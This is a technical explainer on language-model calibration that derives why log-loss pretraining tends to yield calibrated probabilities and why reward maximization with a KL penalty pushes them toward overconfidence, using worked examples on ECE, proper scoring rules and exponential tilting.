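# Why cross-entropy pretraining yields calibration and reward maximization undermines it

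## Calibration and the two stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In much of post-training, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of response more probable.

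Calibration is the agreement between probability and frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A model that answers questions is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are correct, and likewise for every other percentage. Base models are often close to calibrated, although nobody trained them to be. They are often less calibrated after training by reward, usually because their confidence has risen above their accuracy.

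### Measuring calibration

A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because an answer given with 70% confidence is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect many answers, record how confident the model was in each and whether it was judged correct, and sort them into bins by confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with the following result.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
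|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = (20/100 × 0) + (30/100 × 0.10) + (50/100 × 0.20) = 0.13

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a study of image and text classifiers that later work on language models often cites, used ECE as its main measure, along with reliability diagrams. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the first bin is on the diagonal at (50%, 50%), and the other two are below it at (70%, 60%) and (90%,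 70%).

Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are easy to confuse with calibration. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 63%. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For the 100 answers above, AUROC is 0.59. Changing the three bins' confidences to 50%, 60% and 70% lowers the ECE from 0.13 to zero, but accuracy and AUROC stay the same because the answers and their order don't change. Giving every answer a confidence of 63% also lowers the ECE to zero, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the confidences no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

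A rise in ECE after training does not by itself show that a model has lost information about which of its answers are likely to be right. Training that raises all confidences while keeping their order would worsen calibration but preserve that information.

ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put the same number of predictions in each of ten bins, while other researchers use bins of equal width. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that published values depend on binning choices that authors rarely justify. Small differences in ECE between two papers therefore mean little.

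### What each kind of training scores

Pretraining uses log loss, also known as cross-entropy. At each position in a text the network has already spread its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the share that went to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss at that position is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Had it given 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the quantity that pretraining minimises as an average over texts x:

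L = −E [ Σₜ log P(xₜ given x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

At each position, the log loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. It still affects the whole distribution, because probabilities sum to one and similar contexts continue in different ways. For example, a certain kind of sentence might end in one word seven times in ten and in another word the other three times. A model that puts all its probability on the first word incurs an infinite loss whenever the second appears. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

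The second stage usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble prompts with example responses and train the model to predict those responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the prompt tokens. Lambert puts the amount of data at about 10,000 examples in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe and about a million in Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The text that the model has to predict is much narrower than in pretraining, but the loss still scores the model's predicted distribution against text that the model did not write.

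Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores something else. People first compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then generates complete responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model turns each response into a single number. Training raises the expected value of that number, less a penalty for moving too far from the model at the start:

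maximise E [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the distribution in training and π₀ is the reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log ( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. If the reference model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two answers and training moves the split to 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.12. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one lets it move further to increase reward.

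The reward depends only on the sampled response, so a given answer receives the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. The penalty does depend on the model's probabilities, but it compares them with the reference model's, not with how often answers are true.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For math problems, a program compares the final answer with the known solution, and for programming tasks it runs tests on the code. In the simplest version, a response receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. RLVR became the main method for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Lambert, many developers of these models have dropped the KL penalty so that the model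 can explore more freely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same human comparisons as RLHF and does without both the reward model and the sampling. Each training item holds a prompt, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, and the loss is

−log σ ( β log ( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − β log ( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. Lambert derives this formula from the same objective that RLHF maximises, reward minus KL penalty, and for that reason DPO belongs with the reward methods when calibration is at issue. The logarithm in it can mislead. It scores an implied forecast of which response a judge preferred, whereas the logarithm in pretraining scores a forecast of the text.

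### Three things called confidence

The phrase "the model's confidence" has at least three meanings in this literature. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates them with the question of who directed *Fight Club*.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the probability it assigns to an answer token. Given the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and the instruction to reply true or false, a model may put 75% on the token "True". The method works best when one token carries the whole answer, so Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and read the probabilities of the letters. It is harder to apply to free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*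 that a model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of that one answer is split across many strings.

Sampling avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts how often the responses agree. If 95 out of 100 responses name Fincher, the confidence in that answer is 95%. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. Semantic calibration is calibration measured with this kind of confidence. The share in effect estimates the total probability of all the wordings of an answer, so it is still based on the model's output distribution.

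Verbalized confidence is the probability that a model writes in its response, as in "I am 75% sure". The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text. A model could have a well-calibrated distribution over answers and still write "95%" after nearly all of them, because confident phrases are common in its training text or because raters liked them.

Results for one of these measures do not carry over to another. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five models, found average verbalized confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token confidence on the same items. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google that answered 16% of the items correctly, the ECE was poor by both measures, but it was 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by verbalized confidence.

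The same confidence measure can give different results depending on how researchers take it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question-answering datasets (20 settings). They held fixed each model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right, and varied the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt under which the model had produced it. The token score's average AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, passing that of verbalized confidence, which stayed at 0.702.

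The measure with the better ECE switched in 8 of the 20 settings, by a margin that the statistical intervals supported. The token score is a geometric mean over the tokens of an answer, which need not behave like the probability that the answer is correct. This explains some of the poor ECE values, but not the change in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The effect was weaker but still clearly present in the base versions of the same models. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore needs to name the measure and the prompt, and a comparison between a base model and its post-trained successor is reliable only to the extent that both were measured the same way.

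### The pattern and the question

Language models tend to be better calibrated before post-training than after it. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models, up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered answer options, while models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled their probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report also showed that calibration got worse after post-training. In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed. They found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without intermediate reasoning, and that many post-trained models were overconfident.

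Most of this evidence concerns open or older models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

The training objectives may explain why base models are calibrated and why their calibration later declines, without reference to what a model believes. Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Later training maximizes expected reward, which, without other constraints, is highest when the model always gives the best-scoring answer.

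Many descriptions of the same results do mention belief. A credence is a degree of belief, so someone who is 70% sure that it will rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Keeling and Street observe that researchers routinely attribute credences to language models based on the three measures above. Calibration alone does not show that a model has credences, because a table of past rainfall also yields calibrated forecasts and has no beliefs.

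People who attribute credences to a model must also decide what in the model has them, and their answer is a credence-location claim. They might place these degrees of belief in the predictive distribution, so that reward training alters or distorts them. They might also place them in a simulated speaker, the character whose words the model is predicting, or in an internal state that the output reflects well or badly. Others might hold that the model has probabilities but no beliefs. Proponents of each position can offer an explanation of why calibration declines after reward training, but it is unclear whether any position leads to a prediction about calibration that doesn't already follow from the training objectives.

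## Theory: why log loss favours calibrated probabilities

The training-objective account begins with the fact that log loss is a proper scoring rule, which takes only two lines to prove.

### The proof and a worked case

Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

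For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Therefore

L(p) − L(q) = p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0

Expected loss is lowest when q = p and higher for every other report, so log loss is strictly proper. The same two-line proof works for any number of outcomes, including all the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

Take an event with a true probability of 0.7 and three possible reports.

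| Report | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss | Excess over the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The overconfident forecaster does slightly better seven times in ten and much worse the other three. Both overconfident reports do worse than even a report of 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.693. The excess in the last column is the KL divergence KL(truth ‖ report).

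The shape of the logarithm matters. If the loss were instead 1 minus the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the expected losses would be 0.42, 0.34 and 0.304, and reporting a probability of 1 would minimize the expected loss.

In pretraining, a model would therefore minimize its expected loss by giving each token a probability equal to its true frequency after each context, which would also make the model calibrated.

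### A proper loss is not enough

No real model comes close to that optimum. To reach it, a model would have to reproduce the distribution of human writing after every possible context, but training searches only among the functions that a given network can compute, and it stops at an approximate minimum. The proof identifies the best possible forecast but does not establish whether a model with a higher loss is calibrated.

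In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) describe as folklore the idea that optimising a proper loss produces a calibrated model. They cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss. They then show a simple case in which logistic regression's predictions are not well calibrated.

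Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label from an input x with an S-shaped curve, σ(ax + b), and fits a and b by minimising log loss. In the counterexample, labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, and x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 for label 0 and between −1 and 3 for label 1. The ranges overlap between −1 and 1, where a point is equally likely to have either label. Minimising the expected log loss gives b = 0 and a slope a of about 1.45.

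| Input x | Prediction that the label is 1 | Actual frequency of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 1% to 19% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 19% to 81% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 81% to 99% | 100% |

Among points with a prediction of 80%, only half have the label 1. Among points with a prediction of 85%, all of them do.

Logistic regression could have produced a perfectly calibrated model here. With a = b = 0 it predicts 50% everywhere, and half of all points do have the label 1. But this model has a log loss of 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve, because it doesn't distinguish points labelled 1 from points labelled 0. Minimising a proper loss therefore produced a miscalibrated model even though a calibrated one was available. Predicting the true frequencies (0%, 50% and 100%) would give a lower loss than either model, 0.347, but these frequencies change in steps, which no logistic curve can match.

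### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Someone who saw only the predictions in this example, and not x, could still improve them by replacing those below 19% with 0%, those between 19% and 81% with 50%, and those above 81% with 100%. This would lower the loss from 0.424 to 0.347.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a repair of this sort exists for every miscalibrated predictor and for no calibrated one. Let κ be a remapping, a function that takes each predicted probability to another. For any strictly proper loss ℓ, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every κ,

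E [ ℓ(y, f(x)) ] ≤ E [ ℓ(y, κ(f(x))) ]

The proof applies properness to groups of predictions. A remapping must replace every 70% prediction with the same number. If the event happens in 70% of these cases, properness guarantees that no other number has a lower expected loss. If it happens in only 60% of them, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the log loss by about 0.023 per case.

This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day has a high loss, but no remapping of her forecasts would lower it. The condition also helps identify models that should be calibrated. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups and assigns each group a probability. Changing these probabilities can produce any remapping of the tree's predictions, so if no such change lowers a proper loss, the tree should be calibrated.

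A neural network can't easily learn every remapping, especially one with sudden jumps, and nobody expects its calibration to be perfect. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a quantitative version that allows only gradual corrections, which change no faster than the prediction does. If two predictions differ by 0.05, for example, their corrections differ by at most 0.05. They define the post-processing gap as the amount by which the best gradual correction would lower the expected loss.

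They compare the gap with the smooth calibration error (smCE), the largest value of

E [ (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)) ]

over all gradual functions η with values between −1 and 1. Unlike ECE, smCE has no bins, so it doesn't jump when a prediction crosses the edge of one. For squared loss, (y − f(x))², the two quantities bound each other:

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · smCE

The gap needs a different definition for log loss, because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose two kinds of event have true probabilities of 10% and 90%, and a model predicts almost 0% and almost 100%. Its smCE is only about 0.05, but the log loss a correction would save grows without bound as the predictions approach certainty. The new definition therefore applies corrections to the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), which a network computes just before converting it to the predicted probability v, and limits each correction to at most 4 in size. With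 this definition, 2 · smCE² ≤ gap.

If no gradual correction of the logits would reduce the expected log loss by more than 0.005 per prediction, the smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most 0.05. For example, a model that always predicts 55% for a fair coin is off by five percentage points. This error is easy to see on a reliability diagram, but it raises the expected log loss by only about 0.005. Good calibration therefore requires training to find very small reductions in loss.

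### Why large networks plausibly meet the condition

The argument extending these theorems to real networks is informal. A gradual correction is simple enough for a few extra layers to compute. If it lowered the loss noticeably, developers could have added those layers and retrained the network. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, might also have found the correction within the existing layers. Logistic regression cannot make such a correction because its logit must be a linear function of its inputs.

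One version of this argument has been proved. Suppose that training minimises the squared loss plus λ times some measure of the network's complexity, and that adding a gradual correction raises the complexity by at most one unit. A correction that reduced the squared loss by more than λ would lower this sum, so none can remain at the minimum. The remaining gap is therefore at most λ, and smCE is at most √λ. It is still a hypothesis that gradient descent on real networks behaves as if it minimised such a sum. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that their account of real networks is heuristic, and their theorems cover only yes-or-no outcomes.

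Training on a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. The image classifiers examined in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* were poorly calibrated, although networks of that generation also trained on proper losses. Much smaller earlier networks had been well calibrated, and so were many later networks. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between training data and new data. The poorly calibrated classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, confidence close to 100% matches its accuracy on those images, and raising the confidence further still lowers the training loss. The network is less accurate on new images, so the same confidence is too high.

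Many language models train for only about one pass over a very large body of text, so nearly every passage is new to the model when it makes its predictions. A correction that would lower the loss on new text would therefore also lower the training loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers cared mostly about accuracy and often kept training while the loss on new images went up.

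The training-objective account therefore has to be more specific than "log loss produces calibration". The more specific claim is that a flexible model is likely to be calibrated if no simple correction would reduce its log loss on new data. This explanation still doesn't involve belief, but it depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the loss formula.

### From tokens to answers

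The argument so far applies to single predictions, such as the one a language model makes for each token. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory to complete free-form answers, which can be worded in many ways.

The analysis starts with a grouping function that assigns each possible response to a class, such as all responses that name Canberra. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable class, estimated by sampling.

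The counterpart of a remapping is exponential tilting. Each response z receives a weight w(z), and its probability changes to

π′(z) = π(z) · e^w(z) / Σ π(z′) · e^w(z′)

A positive weight makes a response more probable and a negative weight makes it less probable, while the division keeps the probabilities summing to one. Suppose a model is 70% confident that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. Giving every response in the most probable class a weight of −0.44, and all other responses a weight of zero, corrects this by lowering the 70% to 60%.

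| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.343 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | 0.171 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| All Canberra responses | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The three ways of naming Canberra keep their relative probabilities, and only their total probability changes. The change makes the model worse on this question, since Canberra is correct. But across all the questions the model answers with 70% confidence, it lowers the expected log loss by about 0.023 per response.

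By the main theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated in its answers if and only if no tilt of this kind lowers its expected log loss. Each such tilt applies one weight to the whole top class, and that weight depends only on the model's confidence. The theorem holds for every model, grouping and distribution of questions.

The proof rests on the slope of the loss. Take the questions on which the model has a certain confidence and give its top class a small weight. As the weight moves away from zero, the expected log loss changes at the rate

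slope = confidence − accuracy

In the example, the slope is positive (0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10), so lowering the weight reduces the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and no tilt can reduce the loss because log loss is a convex function of the weights (its graph curves upwards everywhere).

The theorem doesn't depend on what the responses mean, so it would apply equally well if the researcher grouped them by first letter. Grouping by meaning can produce calibration only if training can find the corresponding tilts, which depends on what the model can predict about its own responses.

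### What the model must be able to predict

A tilt changes the probabilities of complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To make all Canberra responses less probable, it has to adjust its very first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [ 1 + (e^w − 1) · g ]

Here w is the weight on the top class, and g is the probability that the response ends up in the top class if it continues with that token. In the Canberra example, e^w is 0.643. A response that begins with "Canberra" is always in the top class, so g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Sydney", g is 0 and the factor is 1. "It's" leads to Canberra two times in three, so g is 2/3 and the factor is 0.762.

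To make the correction, the network needs this information about its own continuation before it writes anything, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit of fixed depth can compute the corrected probabilities from the values of g and the overall confidence. If the network cannot work out these values, training has no easy way to reach a correction, though one that would lower the loss may exist.

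They expect a base model to be calibrated in its answers if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers it would give. They test this by training a small add-on to make that prediction.

The argument has several steps, and only one of them has a complete proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated in its answers exactly when no tilt of the top class lowers the loss | Proved |
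| If a model can predict its own answers, the tilts are easy for it to learn | Proved only that a small circuit can compute them, not that training would find it |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned tilt that would lower the loss | Conjectured, with support from a theorem about minimising loss over somewhat larger networks |
| This also holds on each set of test questions separately | Assumed, if the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text |

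The last assumption matters because errors can cancel. A model that is ten points overconfident on trivia and ten points underconfident on arithmetic could look calibrated on a mixture of the two. To be calibrated on both, it must also tell the two kinds of question apart, which models can do easily for most benchmarks. But correcting the model's confidence on a set of questions lowers the overall loss less when less of the pretraining text resembles them. Nakkiran and colleagues also exclude questions about common misconceptions, such as those in the TruthfulQA benchmark, because they are unlike the data the theory covers. The theory concerns calibration to the training text, which may differ from the truth.

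The theory also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. To be calibrated over the full distribution of answers, the model would have to be optimal against a much larger family of tilts, too large to learn from samples.

Long generated texts are evidence that training on log loss does not make a model match its data in every respect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares the entropy of model-generated text with the models' log loss on human text. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is at each step, and it would equal the log loss if the model reproduced the distribution of human text exactly. Instead, the entropy per step rises as the generated text gets longer, and the text's quality declines. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones.

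Cao also proves that one can reduce the entropy without raising the log loss, given a procedure that predicts the future entropy of a text. As with answers, the correction depends on a prediction about text the model has not yet written. This result is consistent with the theory for short answers, but it is a reason not to extend that theory to essays or long derivations.

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from their condition, which they tested in the more than 650 experiments mentioned earlier:

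1. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. A model can usually anticipate what it will answer even if it hasn't settled on the wording. The theory includes no explicit role for the size of the model.
2. Training by reward can break calibration. The theorem needs log loss, and RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise something else. The theory does not rule out calibration after such training, and it doesn't say whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.
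3. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can also break calibration. On a hard math problem, the model often cannot predict its final answer until it has done the steps.

The third prediction is an especially useful test because it also applies to base models. If calibration failed only after reward training, many explanations would fit. If it fails in a base model when the only change is that the model reasons in writing, that points to the condition about self-prediction.

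The second prediction has two versions. The abstract of the 2025 preprint attributes the damage to calibration to instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, while the ICLR 2026 abstract by Nakkiran and colleagues refers to instruction-tuning procedures in general. The theory supports only the claim about reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises log loss, so the theory gives no reason for it to break calibration on questions like those in its training data.

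### Calibration and errors in pretraining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses the slope of the pretraining loss to show that calibration has a drawback. The argument treats a language model as a distribution over whole strings and doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time.

Let p be the distribution of the training text and π the model's distribution. Divide the plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

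δ = | π(A) − p(A) |

For a set of strings A, δ is the absolute difference between π(A), the fraction of the model's outputs that are in A, and p(A), the fraction of the training text that is. If we multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is π(A) − p(A) at s = 1. If the model produces these strings 30% of the time and they make up 25% of the text, the slope is 0.05, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small δ.

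The calculation is the same as for answers, but δ is a weaker measure than ECE. It uses a single threshold, and a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero even if it has learned nothing about language.

Even so, a small δ has consequences. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels a string valid if its probability exceeds the threshold. They test it on an equal mixture of valid strings and random errors, and prove that

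error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − (valid strings / possible errors) − δ

If a person's date of birth never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the correct birthday from the 364 wrong ones, so the classifier can do little better than guess. Its error rate is close to one half, and the bound then implies that the model's error rate is close to one, provided that δ is small. The model has learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates, and it produces dates about as often as the text does, but most of them will be wrong.

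Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that can't be worked out from the rest of the text. The later paper extends it to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". For such facts, the expected error rate is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text has no errors. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for similar errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic.

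The bound also implies that a model that makes few errors on facts it couldn't have learned must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but its distribution is far from that of the training text, which includes statements of people's birthdays.

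A forecaster would consider this system well calibrated, since every answer it gives is correct. But δ measures how far a model departs from its training text. Post-training can therefore increase δ by teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer, without making it overconfident in the answers it does give.

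## Theory: why reward maximisation makes probabilities more extreme

Log loss penalises a model for departing from the true probabilities in either direction. Expected reward does not. For one prompt with possible responses y, the expected reward of a policy π (the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model in training) is

E[r] = Σ π(y) · r(y)

Expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its average reward. Those average rewards don't depend on the policy, so expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose two answers have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second to the first adds 0.004 to the expected reward, whether the first answer currently has 10%, 70% or 98%, so expected reward keeps rising until the first answer has 100%. A policy that splits its answers 70 to 30 has an expected reward of 0.58, compared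 with 0.70 for one that always gives the first answer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always produces it. If several tie, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal, including giving it all to one. Better exploration would not prevent this, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

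Developers often want probabilities to become somewhat more extreme. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers, as a model that matches the distribution of human text might. Korbak and colleagues grant that one may care only about the best output for a translation or a summary, but point out that a full distribution also lets people measure the model's uncertainty, which they can't do after the distribution collapses.

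### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty included, training maximises E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β Σ π(y) · log ( π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

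The objective then becomes

−β · KL(π ‖ π₁) + β log Z

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the only optimum is π = π₁. This is the exponential tilt used earlier for calibrated answers, except that the weights are now the scaled rewards r(y)/β.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π₁ is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. With β below 1, the update counts the same evidence more than once.

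Bayesian updating on correctness can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model answers 100 similar questions, giving answer A to 70 of them and answer B to 30. A is correct on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%, but the model cannot tell which are which. It will give A and be right about 49 times, and give B and be right about 9 times, so A makes up 84% of its 58 correct responses. Conditioning on correctness has raised the probability of A from 70% to 84%. The update is valid, but 84% is the probability that the model answered A given that it was right, while the probability that A is right is still 70%.

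The same count applies to training that keeps only a model's correct responses and then fits them with log loss. In the example, log loss would teach the model to answer A 84% of the time. A proper loss calibrates the model to whatever text it scores, and here a reward has already selected that text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, interpret such filtering methods as approximations to a reward-weighted target.

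### A worked example

The following calculation is this reference's own. It rests on three assumptions:

1. The base model is calibrated and gives the possible answers probabilities pᵢ.
2. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0.
3. The policy cannot tell apart questions that look alike to the base model.

The third assumption needs some defence, because every question has a fixed answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) observes that the objective probability that a given answer is correct is 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. If 1,000 questions look the same to the model and answer A is right for 700 of them, the model has to give all 1,000 the same answer probabilities. Its average reward for answering A is 0.7.

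In general, the expected reward of answer i is pᵢ. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(pᵢ/β)

With two answers, and with logit p standing for ln(p/(1 − p)) as before, this simplifies to

logit q = logit p + (2p − 1)/β

| Base model's probability, and actual frequency | β = 1 | β = 1/3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 89% | 99% |
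| 80% | 88% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.996% |

The first column still gives the accuracy, since the questions and their answers haven't changed. At β = 1/3, the answer that the policy gives a probability of 89% is right 70% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy is zero when accuracy is 50%, reaches 19 points at 70% and shrinks to 9 points at 90%, so the points on a reliability diagram would fall below the diagonal and return to it at both ends.

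The policy loses calibration but becomes more accurate when one answer is sampled per question. Where the calibrated base model gives one answer 70% and the other 30%, its samples are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Samples from the policy with β = 1/3 are right 65% of the time, and a policy that always gave the likelier answer would be right 70% of the time.

Near p = 0.5, the tilt resembles lowering the temperature, the constant that divides all logits. Since 2p − 1 is roughly half of logit p in this range, logit q is roughly logit p multiplied by 1 + 1/(2β), which is the same as dividing the temperature by that number. At β = 1/3 the factor is 2.5. For a base probability of 60%, this approximation gives 73%, which matches the table. For a base probability of 90%, it gives 99.6% instead of the tilt's 99.0%, because the reward term can never exceed 1/β, whereas a logit has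 no upper limit. The resemblance may help explain why Kadavath and colleagues could repair an RLHF model's calibration with a single temperature.

Overconfidence comes from the third assumption. If the policy instead learned to separate all 1,000 questions, each correct response would gain a factor of exp(1/β), the case that *SAGE* (2026) analyses for rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1/3, a correct answer that began at 70% would rise to 98%, and one that began at 30% would rise to 90%. The policy's most probable answer would always be right, so its confidence would be slightly too low.

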